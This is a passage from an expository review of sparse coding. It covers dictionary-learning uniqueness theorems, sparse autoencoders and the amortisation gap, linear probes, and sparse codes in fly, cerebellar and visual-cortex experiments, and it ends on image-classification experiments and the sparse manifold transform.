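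Even a perfect fit would prove little without a uniqueness theorem, since another dictionary might fit equally well. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved one that Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, describe as the most general before their own. It assumes noiseless inputs and the following conditions:

- different codes with at most k active atoms always produce different inputs;
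- every code has exactly k active atoms;
- every possible set of k atoms appears in at least k + 1 inputs;
- any k + 1 codes with the same active atoms span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different active atoms span k + 1.

The theorem assumes that the rival dictionary and its codes also meet these conditions, so it does not exclude a rival that violates them. Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction by proving that, if the true dictionary satisfies the first condition and the inputs are varied enough, any dictionary with the same number of atoms that codes every input with at most k of them matches the true one up to the order and scale of the atoms.

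The idea of the proof is easiest to see for k = 2. Inputs made from atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane, as do inputs made from atoms 1 and 3. Another dictionary that also uses two atoms per input has to produce the same planes. These two planes meet in the line through atom 1, so the other dictionary needs an atom on that line. Larger k requires more rounds of intersection.

For a dictionary of m atoms with k active in each input, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires (k + 1)(m choose k) inputs if their coefficients are random and every active set appears k + 1 times. With 16 atoms and three active, that is 2,240 inputs. A stronger version, in which one fixed set of codes works for every suitable dictionary, requires 940,800. For the GPT-2 dictionary, with 36 of 16,896 atoms active, even the first formula gives more than 10¹¹² inputs. Hillar and Sommer note that in computer experiments with moderate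 compression, learning seems to succeed with less data than their bounds require, but the theorem does not guarantee the result in those cases.

Language data also violate the assumptions in ways that more text would not fix. Many combinations of features never occur, and nobody knows the true number of atoms. An alternative dictionary with more atoms than the true one can include an extra atom for two features that often occur together, and code the pair with one coefficient instead of two.

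### The SAE encoder as a single step of optimisation

Iterative soft thresholding minimises ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ by repeating two operations. It moves the code down the gradient of the reconstruction error, then shrinks every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If coefficients cannot be negative, one step of size η is

a ← max(0, a + 2ηDᵀ(x − Da) − ηλ)

Starting from a = 0, the first step gives

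a = max(0, 2ηDᵀx − ηλ)

This has the same form as the simplest SAE encoder, although a trained SAE usually learns its encoder weights separately from its atoms. With η = λ = 1, it is the encoder with doubled atoms and a constant of −1 that gave (1, 3, 1) in the plane when the input was twice the second atom.

Further steps subtract Da, the part of the input that the current code already accounts for, so overlapping atoms compete. With η = 1/3 and λ = 0.3, the first step for the same input gives about (0.57, 1.23, 0.57). Each later step lowers the first and third coefficients by 1/30 and raises the second by 1/30. After 18 steps only the second atom remains, and the code then settles at (0, 1.85, 0), which has the right atom with its coefficient shrunk by the L1 penalty, as usual. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) presents each step as a layer of a neural network. Stacking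 several such layers and training their weights gives learned ISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, whereas a standard SAE has only the first layer.

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code a fixed encoder produces for an input and the best code for that input. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder always has such a gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the code can be recovered.

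The proof starts with N inputs that each contain one feature. For each input, the matching unit must output the feature's strength, and every other unit's weighted sum must be zero or negative. If an input contains both features 1 and 2, unit 1 must still output the strength of feature 1. Because the weighted sums are linear, unit 1's sum for this input is its sum for feature 1 alone plus its sum for feature 2 alone. The first is already correct, so the second must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so the N × N table of sums is non-zero only on its diagonal and has rank N. But every sum depends on the input only through M activations, so the rank can be at most M, which is smaller than N.

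The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues say that it does not conflict with earlier results in which a one-layer encoder, started close to the true dictionary, recovers most codes drawn from a particular random distribution. The theorem does not estimate the size of the gap.

### How much the gap matters in experiments

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the absolute correlations. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising the code for each input gave the highest score. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE. But optimising the codes with the SAE's learned dictionary did not clearly improve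 on the SAE's own encoder, which suggests that the dictionary also contributed to the SAE's lower score.

Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with new combinations of features. Optimising the code for each input gave nearly perfect results with the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap when they used the SAE's dictionary. They conclude that dictionary learning is the main obstacle, because the SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites a consistent finding on language models by Sun and colleagues, that extra soft-thresholding steps improved reconstruction in one kind of SAE but hardly changed how well linear probes worked on its codes.

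Better inference did not clearly improve interpretability either. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues compared a standard SAE, an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, and a method that optimised the codes for 100 steps per batch. They used GPT-4o to score the interpretability of 500 latents from each. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and the optimised codes, but 0.83 for the SAE with the larger encoder. The larger encoder is also amortised, so avoiding amortisation cannot explain its lead over the optimised codes. O'Neill and colleagues think the optimised method did poorly because they had not tuned it well, and they cannot yet explain the larger encoder's advantage.

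### From trained networks to interpretable codes

Klindt and colleagues combine these ideas into a three-step argument that sparse coding should make a network's activations interpretable. They assume that latent variables, such as the objects and colours in a scene, generate images through an unknown non-linear process.

1. A network trained to classify the images recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. This rests on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues.
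2. If few latent variables are active at once, sparse coding undoes the linear map, apart from the order and scale of the variables.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables, a measure of interpretability stands in for them. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true variable is fully interpretable and that any mixture is less so. The score is then highest when each unit matches one variable.

The first two steps rest on different assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are latent variables, but the argument uses sparse coding because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the variables lie on a sphere, where typically all of them are non-zero, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. The theorem therefore makes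 linear mixing more plausible when features are sparse and outnumber dimensions, but doesn't prove it.

The theorem also requires the network and its readout to reach the global minimum of the training loss, which ordinary training cannot guarantee. Another difficulty is that if activations add up, a blue triangle with a red square gives the same total as a blue square with a red triangle. Klindt and colleagues list this "binding problem" as an open question. A network could use separate features for combinations such as "blue triangle", but this would greatly increase the number of features to recover.

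Recovery also requires sparse coding itself to succeed. With a fixed dictionary and an L1 penalty, inference is convex, although Klindt and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to non-convex inference. Learning the dictionary is non-convex, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that SAEs fail at this step.

### When a linear probe can read one feature

A researcher interested in a single feature may not need the whole code. Borobia and colleagues give an exact test of whether a linear probe, a linear readout trained on activations, could detect that feature without error. In their model, features are either on or off and the activations are the sum of the active atoms. For feature i, they calculate

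κᵢ = min over z of max(Σ z⁺, 1 + Σ z⁻), subject to D₋ᵢ z = dᵢ and |zⱼ| ≤ 1

Here D₋ᵢ is the dictionary without atom i, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative entries of z. The entries of z are the weights that combine the other atoms into atom i. The positive entries give a state in which feature i is off, and the negative entries give the features that accompany i in a state in which it is on. Both states produce the same activations, so no readout can distinguish them. Fractional entries describe averages of several states. These averages also matter, because a linear readout that labels every state correctly must also separate averages of states with feature i on from averages of states with it off. A probe can detect feature i with up to s features active exactly when κᵢ exceeds s.

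In the three-atom example, the second atom equals the first plus the third, so z = (1, 1) and κ₂ = 2. A probe for the second feature works if only one feature is active at a time and fails if two can be active at once.

Borobia and colleagues applied the test to small networks they had trained on sparse features, with twice as many features as dimensions. The choice of loss made a large difference. With 50 dimensions and a loss based on the fourth power of the error, the lowest κ of any feature averaged 4.49, so a probe could typically detect every feature when up to four were active. Over four million states meet that condition. Cover's theorem rules out linear separation for nearly all labellings of that many points in 50 dimensions, but labelling them by whether one particular feature is on is far from arbitrary. With squared error, the lowest κ was 1.00, so the worst feature had no error-free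 probe.

Random dictionaries of that size averaged 3.16. The relative advantage of training shrank as the networks grew, from 42 per cent at 50 dimensions to 18 per cent at 400. Non-linear recovery has a much higher limit. In a random dictionary of 100 atoms in 50 dimensions, any 50 atoms are linearly independent, so without noise a code with up to 25 active atoms is unique, although finding it might require searching through subsets of atoms.

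On the 40 published matrices, Borobia and colleagues used a test that takes less computation and finds a number of active features at which some feature is certain to have no error-free probe. Every matrix reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random matrix of the same shape. These are worst-case results, and a probe that fails on a few rare combinations may still be right almost all the time. However, the on-or-off model makes the task easier by leaving out weak activations. If a feature's strength can be arbitrarily close to zero, no probe can distinguish its weakest activations from its absence.

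### Recovered causes and interpretable units

Even when an algorithm recovers the atoms that generated the data, a person may not be able to interpret them. If a program generates data from random atoms, for example, the correctly recovered atoms will look like noise. Hillar and Sommer give a less extreme example with photographs. When 16 × 16 patches were compressed by half with a random matrix, sparse coding of the compressed patches learned atoms that also looked random. The code was nevertheless correct, because correlating each coefficient with the original patches revealed the localised, striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs.

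An interpretable unit can also fail to match any single feature that generated the input. Suppose the first and third atoms in the plane stand for "pink" and "elephant", which often occur together. The second atom is their sum, so a unit for it is easy to describe as "pink elephant". This unit violates Klindt and colleagues' assumption that mixtures are harder to interpret, and it gives a sparser code than the two original features. Neither the sparsity penalty nor a high interpretability score would therefore reveal the mistake.

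## Recordings and manipulations in animal brains

Dasgupta and Tosh modelled their random expansion on the fruit fly's olfactory system, where physiologists can record from each stage and switch off single neurons. Sensory neurons with the same type of receptor send their signals to the same glomerulus, one of about 50 clusters. From there, projection neurons carry the signals to the mushroom body, which stores learned associations. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) reports about 150 projection neurons and 2,000 Kenyon cells, which form the expanded layer, in each half of the brain. The number of Kenyon cells varies between flies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) reports 2,597 and 2,580 in the two hemispheres of one brain but 1,917 in a hemisphere of another.

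Kenyon cells send their signals to a small number of output neurons, which steer the fly towards or away from an odour. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024) explain how this circuit learns in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*. Punishment releases dopamine, which weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells active at the time to output neurons that promote approach. An output neuron is therefore close to a linear readout with a crude learning rule, which in theory is the kind of readout that gains most from a sparse code. If a second odour activates many of the same Kenyon cells, the fly will tend to avoid that odour too.

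### How sparse the fly's code is

In *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons*, Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent (2008) recorded from 71 Kenyon cells in live flies, testing each cell with about ten odours. They counted a response only if the cell's firing rose well above its baseline in at least half the trials. On average, an odour activated 6 ± 5 per cent of these cells, compared with 59 ± 14 per cent of 37 projection neurons. Accounts of the fly often repeat these averages. In locusts, the equivalent figures were 11 and 64 per cent. As many as a fifth of the projection neurons, however, responded to few odours.

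The 6 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a response. According to Parnas and colleagues, 5 to 10 per cent of Kenyon cells respond reliably to an odour, while about 20 per cent respond unreliably. The unreliable cells may still help distinguish very similar odours, which can activate nearly the same reliable cells.

Turner and colleagues traced much of the sparseness to the cells' high firing threshold. A Kenyon cell's voltage has to rise by about 21.5 millivolts before it fires, but a single input raises it by only about 1.4 millivolts, and the effect fades within roughly a hundredth of a second. Each cell receives input from only about ten projection neurons, and several of them have to be active at nearly the same time for it to fire. A model with these measured values reproduced the 6 per cent response rate for the one odour they simulated.

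To test whether the code separates odours, they compared 40 Kenyon cells with published recordings from 24 types of sensory neuron. They represented each of eight odours as a list of firing rates and measured the angle between each pair of lists. Of the 28 pairs of odours, 24 were further apart in the Kenyon cells than in the sensory neurons. The four exceptions all involved methyl salicylate, which strongly activates only one of the 24 types of sensory neuron and so was already distinct. However, the antennal lobe also transforms the signals before they reach the Kenyon cells, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expansion. The sample was also small, since at a response rate of 6 per cent only two or three of the 40 cells would respond to each odour.

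### Blocking the inhibition

These recordings show how the fly represents odours, but not whether it needs a sparse code to tell them apart. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, tested this by manipulating APL, a single large neuron in each hemisphere. Kenyon cells excite APL, and APL inhibits Kenyon cells. They used a protein that stops a neuron from passing on its signals when the fly is warm, and a genetic method that switched on the protein at random in both, one or neither of a fly's APL neurons. They tested 694 flies individually, then dissected each one to see which neurons had been affected. Flies with neither neuron affected served as controls, because they had the same genetic background and exposure to heat.

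Each fly received electric shocks while smelling one odour and then chose between that odour and another. In the difficult version, the two odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. In the easy version, the second odour was an unrelated chemical, δ-decalactone. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked did worse than controls on the similar mixtures but equally well on the dissimilar odours. At 21 °C, when the blocking protein was inactive, they matched controls on both. A further test confirmed that the effect of blocking APL differed between the two pairs (P = 0.009), a difference that the separate results for each pair could not establish.

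Imaging showed that blocking APL made the responses to the two mixtures broader and more alike. In the easy task, it also broadened the response to the 4:1 mixture but did not make it more similar to the response to δ-decalactone. This difference may explain why blocking APL impaired only the harder task. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparseness helps only to the extent that it reduces overlap between responses.

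The experiment is strong evidence that this inhibition helps flies discriminate similar odours, but weaker evidence that sparseness is the reason. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL could have had other effects. A decisive test would activate chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different amounts of overlap, which was not technically possible at the time. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) describes related experiments in mice, in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus with sparse activity. Reactivating the cells that had encoded a frightening experience was enough to trigger recall, but this does not show that sparseness keeps memories distinct.

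*Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* (2018) reports that strongly reducing APL's activity in fly larvae impaired learning about an odour even when there was no second odour to distinguish it from. The paper suggests that the odour stood out less from background input to the Kenyon cells. This would still be a problem of overlap, but not one limited to similar odours. However, earlier experiments had found that reducing APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter could improve learning. Lin and colleagues found that this milder intervention left the code about as sparse as before, so a modest increase in Kenyon-cell activity may strengthen memories without making them less distinct.

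An animal may fail to discriminate between two odours even when its neural code separates them. Parnas and colleagues describe flies that learned to avoid one odour and could tell it from a similar one when choosing between the two. Yet the same flies avoided the similar odour when the alternative was an unrelated one. Behaviour therefore depends on how the circuit reads the code as well as on how much the responses overlap.

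### Changing the number of Kenyon cells

Lin and colleagues changed the activity of the expanded layer but not its size. Ahmed, Rajagopalan and colleagues altered the layer's size and wiring during development in *Input density tunes Kenyon cell sensory responses in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2023), first circulated as *Hacking brain development to test models of sensory coding*. They found that a Kenyon cell's selectivity depended on how many inputs it received, but not on how many other Kenyon cells there were. Flies with fewer Kenyon cells could still perform a simple discrimination. Flies with extra cells did better, and flies whose Kenyon cells had more inputs did worse.

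Parnas and colleagues report that when experimenters add or remove Kenyon cells, projection neurons make more or fewer terminals, so each Kenyon cell keeps its usual number of inputs. This helps separate the effect of cell number from the effect of each cell's wiring, and makes the comparison close to widening a random expansion while keeping the rule for each unit fixed. The results for extra cells may not apply to flies that naturally have more of them, because the whole-brain study found that flies compensate differently for natural variation in cell number.

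Ahmed and colleagues found that a wider layer improved discrimination and less selective units impaired it, which supports the separability claim. Both results could hold even if no Kenyon cell represented anything a person could name. Each cell takes input from a mostly random set of projection neurons, although some food-related channels reach the same cell more often than expected by chance. Parnas and colleagues report that odours that produce similar patterns in one fly also do so in others. A readout can use these similarities even if no individual cell has the same meaning in two flies.

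### The cerebellum

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the cerebellum also uses expansion to learn. Mossy fibres bring sensory and motor signals to a much larger population of granule cells, which send their outputs to Purkinje cells. In the theory, few granule cells are active at once, so a Purkinje cell can learn a response to one pattern with little effect on its responses to others.

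In *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, Cayco-Gajic and colleagues modelled a ball of cerebellar tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. They trained a linear readout to sort activity patterns into random classes, using either the mossy fibres or the granule cells as input. When each granule cell had two to five connections, learning from the granule cells was up to eight times faster than learning from the mossy fibres. With 16 connections, it could be slower. Densely connected granule cells share many inputs, so their activity becomes correlated and the extra cells add less.

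Real granule cells have between two and seven inputs, which fits the model's best range. But this doesn't show that pattern separation is the reason for the wiring, since the model covered only one task. The benefit may also be hard to detect in recordings. In the model, when inputs were strongly correlated, the reduction in correlation appeared only if the analysis included more than half of the granule cells.

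Kita, Albergaria and colleagues (2021), in *GluA4 facilitates cerebellar expansion coding and enables associative memory formation*, studied granule cells in mice that lacked GluA4, a component of the receptors that receive mossy-fibre signals. Mossy fibres produced currents in these cells that were about 80 per cent smaller than normal. The cells partly compensated through weaker background inhibition and stronger currents through another type of receptor, but they still fired less often and later than normal. A network model with these changes was worse at separating patterns and learning.

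The mice walked with generally normal coordination but failed to learn a conditioned eyeblink, in which an animal learns to close its eye at a signal that comes before a puff of air. This supports a role for granule cells in associative learning, but it doesn't show that their activity needs to be sparse. The mutation made granule cells harder to activate, whereas Lin and colleagues made Kenyon cells easier to activate by blocking APL. Learning may have failed because too little information reached the Purkinje cells. Kita and colleagues note that losing GluA4 also weakens signals in parts of the auditory brainstem, thalamus and hippocampus, so the learning deficit might not come entirely from the cerebellum.

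Recordings from normal mice challenge the sparse part of the theory more directly. Giovannucci and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, used calcium imaging to record granule cells while mice learned a conditioned eyeblink. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the monitored cells had acquired a response related to the learned movement. Calcium imaging blurs activity over time, so cells that fire at different moments can appear active together. Even so, two-thirds is far more than Marr and Albus would have expected.

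Expansion can still be useful when activity is dense, since many movements require smooth functions of the kind that denser codes handled better in Xie and colleagues' model. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that granule cells must fire sparsely than against the idea that expansion makes learning easier.

### Visual cortex and "concept cells"

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse coding and decorrelation in primary visual cortex during natural vision*, recorded from neurons in awake macaques while the animals viewed image sequences that imitated natural viewing. A neuron responded more selectively when the image extended beyond its classical receptive field, the small region where a stimulus alone can make it fire. This supports the idea that the visual cortex uses context to make its code sparser. However, they measured lifetime sparseness, which is how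 selectively each neuron responds across images, and not how many neurons were active for one image.

Froudarakis and colleagues (2014), in *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates readout of natural scenes through increased sparseness*, recorded from up to 500 neurons at once. Natural films produced sparser population activity than control films without the same higher-order structure, and the scene the mouse was seeing was easier to identify from that activity. The effect appeared in anaesthetised and active awake mice, but not in quiet awake mice. The result links sparseness to easier readout, but it doesn't show that sparseness caused the improvement, because the films also differed in content. It also doesn't show whether a person could say what each neuron represents.

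Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, provide better evidence about legibility. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quiroga et al., 2005) used such electrodes and reported a neuron that responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, but not to most other pictures. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. The response to the written name can't be explained only by what the photographs looked like.

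Still, the recordings don't establish that a neuron responds to just one concept. A session can include only about a hundred pictures, often of people and places the patient knows, and a neuron has to respond to at least one of them before anyone can describe it. Another neuron in the study responded to Jennifer Aniston and, in later testing, also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, so "a character from *Friends*" might describe the neuron better than either name.

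Waydo and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe*, estimated how sparse the code is from the proportion of pictures that activated each neuron. They concluded that roughly half a per cent of the neurons respond to a typical item. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. Some of those things might be closely related, as the two actresses are, but a hundred pictures are too few to distinguish a neuron that responds to one broad concept from one that responds to many unrelated concepts.

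## Experiments on images: learned dictionaries and linear classifiers

A recording session in a hospital covers about a hundred pictures, but a researcher with a computer model can inspect every unit and test the code on thousands of images. Early experiments examined the atoms that an algorithm learns when it builds a sparse code from photographs. Later experiments measured how well simple classifiers could sort images using such codes, and found that much of the benefit of these codes did not depend on learning the atoms.

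### Learning atoms from photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges and stripes at a particular place, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether a preference for sparse codes is enough to produce units like these. They trained on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels.

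They first whitened the photographs with a filter that evens out the variance across scales. Natural scenes vary much more in broad, gradual changes of brightness than in fine detail, so without whitening, an algorithm that minimises squared error would mostly learn the broad changes. The filter also suppressed the finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts. The dictionary had 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. But by a rough count, only 120 of those 256 dimensions lie below the filter's cutoff, so the dictionary was mildly overcomplete relative to the information that remained.

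The objective was the usual sum of squared error and a sparsity penalty. In the main experiment, the penalty for each coefficient a was log(1 + (a/σ)²), where σ is a constant. If two codes have the same Euclidean length, the penalty is lower for the one with all its activity in one coefficient. With σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71). Two other penalties, including the L1 norm, gave similar results.

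Training alternated between codes and atoms. With the atoms fixed, the code for each patch is the point at which this equation settles:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the patch, Cᵢⱼ is the inner product of atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. As in iterative soft thresholding, overlapping atoms compete to represent the patch, and the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero.

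After every 100 patches, Olshausen and Field changed each atom by

Δdᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (x − Da)⟩

where η is a small step size and the angle brackets denote an average over patches. Each atom moves towards whatever the code failed to reconstruct when that atom was active. They also adjusted the atoms' lengths to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Starting from random atoms, the dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

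They first tested the method on artificial images made from a few single pixels, gratings, or overlapping Gabor functions (striped patches that fade out from the centre). In all three cases, the learned atoms matched the components used to generate the images.

On the photographs, the vast majority of atoms became small, oriented patterns, each confined to one part of the patch and one range of scales. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of real simple cells. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is higher for sparser codes, was 7.0 with random atoms and 20 with learned ones. Only the increase is due to learning, because choosing a sparse code for each patch makes the coefficients sparser whatever the atoms are.

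PCA gave very different results. On 8 × 8 patches, its components spread across the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like any known receptive field. A few of the first components did look oriented, but Olshausen and Field showed that edges were not the reason, because random noise with the same amount of variation at each scale as a photograph contains no edges but produces components that look identical. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which are the same in the noise as in the photograph. An edge occurs where patterns at many scales line up at one place, and finding one requires more than pairwise correlations.

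The learned atoms are interpretable in a limited sense. A person can describe one as "a dark-to-light edge at the lower left, tilted by 30 degrees", but this describes pixels rather than anything in the scene. The experiment also did not test any readout. Olshausen and Field argued that the code would help later stages because its coefficients were closer to statistically independent, but they left open how those stages would respond.

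Larger dictionaries contain other kinds of atoms besides edges. Olshausen (2009) describes blobs, ridge-like functions and gratings in overcomplete dictionaries. He notes that this agrees with Rehn and Sommer's finding that a strict form of sparseness, applied to an overcomplete dictionary, produces several families of atoms that better match the variety of receptive fields in the visual cortex. The atoms learned from photographs thus depend on the size of the dictionary and the sparsity rule as well as on the photographs, which makes it hard to treat any one dictionary as the set of features that photographs are made of. The uniqueness theorems do not resolve this problem, because they assume that the number of atoms is known.

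### How much the learning algorithm matters

By 2011, researchers had proposed many algorithms for learning features from unlabelled images, but had usually compared them in systems that also differed in other ways. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared several of them in the same system, varying one setting at a time. The comparison was mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

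The system learned K features from small random image patches, with or without whitening. It then computed these features for patches all over an image, added up each feature's values within each quarter of the image, and gave the 4K sums to a linear classifier. To learn the features, it used a sparse autoencoder, a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic network with one hidden layer), a mixture of Gaussians, or K-means clustering, which represents the data by K typical patches called centroids. The autoencoder, an older design than today's SAEs, penalized each unit's average activity.

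Coates and colleagues converted the centroids into features in two ways. The "hard" code sets the feature of the nearest centroid to 1 and all others to 0. The "triangle" code is

fₖ(x) = max(0, μ − zₖ)

where zₖ is the distance from the patch to centroid k and μ is the average distance to all the centroids. It turns off every centroid that is further away than average, which is roughly half of them.

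With 1,600 features, the triangle code classified 77.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The sparse autoencoder reached 73.4 per cent, the Boltzmann machine 72.4, and the hard code 68.6, compared with 37.3 for a classifier on raw pixels. Increasing the triangle code to 4,000 features raised its score to 79.6 per cent, then the best published result. The hard code activates only one unit, the minimum for a non-zero code, but it scored 9.3 points lower than the triangle code, which uses the same clustering method and activates half its units.

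The other settings mattered about as much as the algorithm:

- Accuracy generally rose with width for every algorithm, from 100 features to 1,600.
- Computing features at every second pixel instead of every pixel cost at least 3 percentage points, and at every fourth pixel at least 5.
- Patches of 6 × 6 pixels worked better overall than patches of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12.
- Whitening was crucial for the clustering methods but had mixed effects on the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine.

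On NORB, a set of images of toys, the algorithms' accuracy ranged from 96.2 to 97.0 per cent with 1,600 features, and even the hard code reached 96.9. Coates and colleagues took this as a sign that most of the performance came from the structure of the system. On STL-10, which has only 100 labelled examples per class, the triangle code's accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent, though this was still well above the 31.8 per cent for raw pixels.

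Their explanation is essentially the argument from Cover's theorem, applied to any non-linear projection. It fits the effect of width, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. A 6 × 6 colour patch has 108 numbers, so 1,600 features expand each patch about fifteenfold. A whole image, however, goes from 3,072 numbers to 6,400 sums, only about twice as many. Summing features over a quarter of the image also makes the result less sensitive to an edge's exact position, a benefit unrelated to Cover's theorem.

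The classifier also does not necessarily receive a sparse code. Each sum covers about 180 patch positions, so with the triangle code hardly any of the 6,400 sums are zero. With the hard code, at most about 180 of the 1,600 sums in each quarter can be non-zero. The results therefore support wide, non-linear codes for patches more clearly than they support sparse input to a linear readout.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

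Sparse coding had also done well in image recognition, but it was unclear whether this was due to its atoms or its encoder, the method for computing the code. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, answered this by testing every dictionary with every encoder. Some dictionaries contained learned atoms, some contained randomly chosen image patches, and one contained random noise. Each had 1,600 atoms for whitened 6 × 6 colour patches.

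One of the encoders minimised the L1 objective separately for every patch. Two others used orthogonal matching pursuit, one with at most one active atom and the other with at most ten. The simplest was a soft threshold, which has the same form as the simplest SAE encoder. Its weights are the atoms themselves, so only the threshold has to be chosen. Every encoder put positive and negative responses in separate features, which gave the linear classifier 12,800 inputs per image.

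This table gives the cross-validated accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for five of their nine dictionaries:

| Dictionary | One active atom | Up to ten active atoms | L1 sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8 | 71.5 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| L1 sparse coding | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
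| Matching pursuit, ten atoms | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

With any of these dictionaries, the best encoder is about eight percentage points more accurate than the worst. Replacing a random-noise dictionary with the best learned one adds five or six points with most encoders, and using random patches gives much of that gain without any learning. On the test images, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1 per cent, slightly more than the 78.8 per cent from sparse coding that used the L1 objective for both the atoms and the codes.

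Coates and Ng conclude that the atoms only need to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that a few of them lie close to any new patch. Random noise covers it poorly because most directions in the space do not resemble any image patch. Dasgupta and Tosh later gave a similar theoretical reason for drawing the rows of a random expansion from the data. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries, as Asghari and colleagues later found on tabular data.

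The choice of encoder mattered more when labels were scarce. Caltech 101 contains photographs of objects in 101 categories, and the classifier had 30 labelled examples of each. With a dictionary of random samples, L1 sparse coding reached 72.6 per cent accuracy and the soft threshold reached 64.3. Learning the dictionary did not improve the sparse coding result. On STL-10, sparse coding reached 59.0 per cent and the soft threshold 54.9. On CIFAR-10, the two encoders were about equal with many labels, but sparse coding was much better with few. The soft threshold did worse on Caltech 101 partly because the threshold was fixed. When Coates and Ng set it separately for each input, so that exactly 20 features were active, accuracy with a learned dictionary rose from 67.7 to 70.1 per cent.

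These experiments fairly cleanly separate the claim that sparse codes are useful from the claim that their features are interpretable. A linear classifier using random-noise atoms reached 74.0 per cent accuracy, five points below the best learned atoms with the same encoder, though no one could say what a random-noise atom stands for. A classifier's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the units of a code are meaningful. Learned edge-like atoms also did not help the classifier much more than arbitrary pieces of photographs did.

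A single layer of 6,000 atoms reached 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, the best known result at the time. Ng and Coates reached 82.0 per cent in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, using several layers of features from similarly simple training. Deep networks trained on unlabelled images have since passed 90 per cent, so the absolute scores are now of historical interest.

### The sparse manifold transform

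A sparse code treats every pair of atoms as equally different. If an edge moves by one pixel, one atom may switch off and another switch on, and nothing in the code shows that the two atoms are almost the same. As a result, the code for a video can change a great deal from one frame to the next while the picture hardly changes. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, proposed to restore the missing information with a second step. After sparse coding has expanded the input, a matrix P maps the code a to a much shorter vector:

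β = Pa

The sparse manifold transform treats the atoms as landmarks on a smooth surface. An edge-like atom has a horizontal position, a vertical position, an angle and a scale, so the atoms for photographs sample a four-dimensional surface. Each column of P gives one atom's position in the new space. The 2018 method learns P from sequences by making β follow as straight a path as possible while the input changes smoothly.

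In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues used 300 landmarks on a flat disc, and the method learned from points moving across the disc in straight lines. Two of the resulting coordinates were enough to locate a single point but could not represent several, which matters because a photograph usually contains several edges at once. When they kept 21 coordinates, they could recover the positions of four points shown together, apart from small shifts. They chose 21 with the scaling rule from compressed sensing in mind.

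#### Two entangled spirals

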